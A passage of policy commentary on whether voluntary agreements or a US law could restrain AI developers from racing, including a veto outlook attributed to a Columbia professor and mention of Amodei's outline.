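If one defector is enough to cause a disaster, as his argument for a law suggests, the developers are in the all-or-nothing version of the example, where a voluntary agreement is easiest to keep. But the agreement still fails if even one developer thinks the danger is small, because that developer sees nothing to lose by racing. A law would matter most for restraining that developer, and its rivals would need the law mainly as assurance that the developer was bound too.

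An American law would not bind Chinese developers, and it may not come soon. Democrats take control of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation that passes. Unless enough Republicans join the Democrats to override a veto, the parts of Amodei's outline most likely to take effect in the next two years are those that companies adopt on their own.
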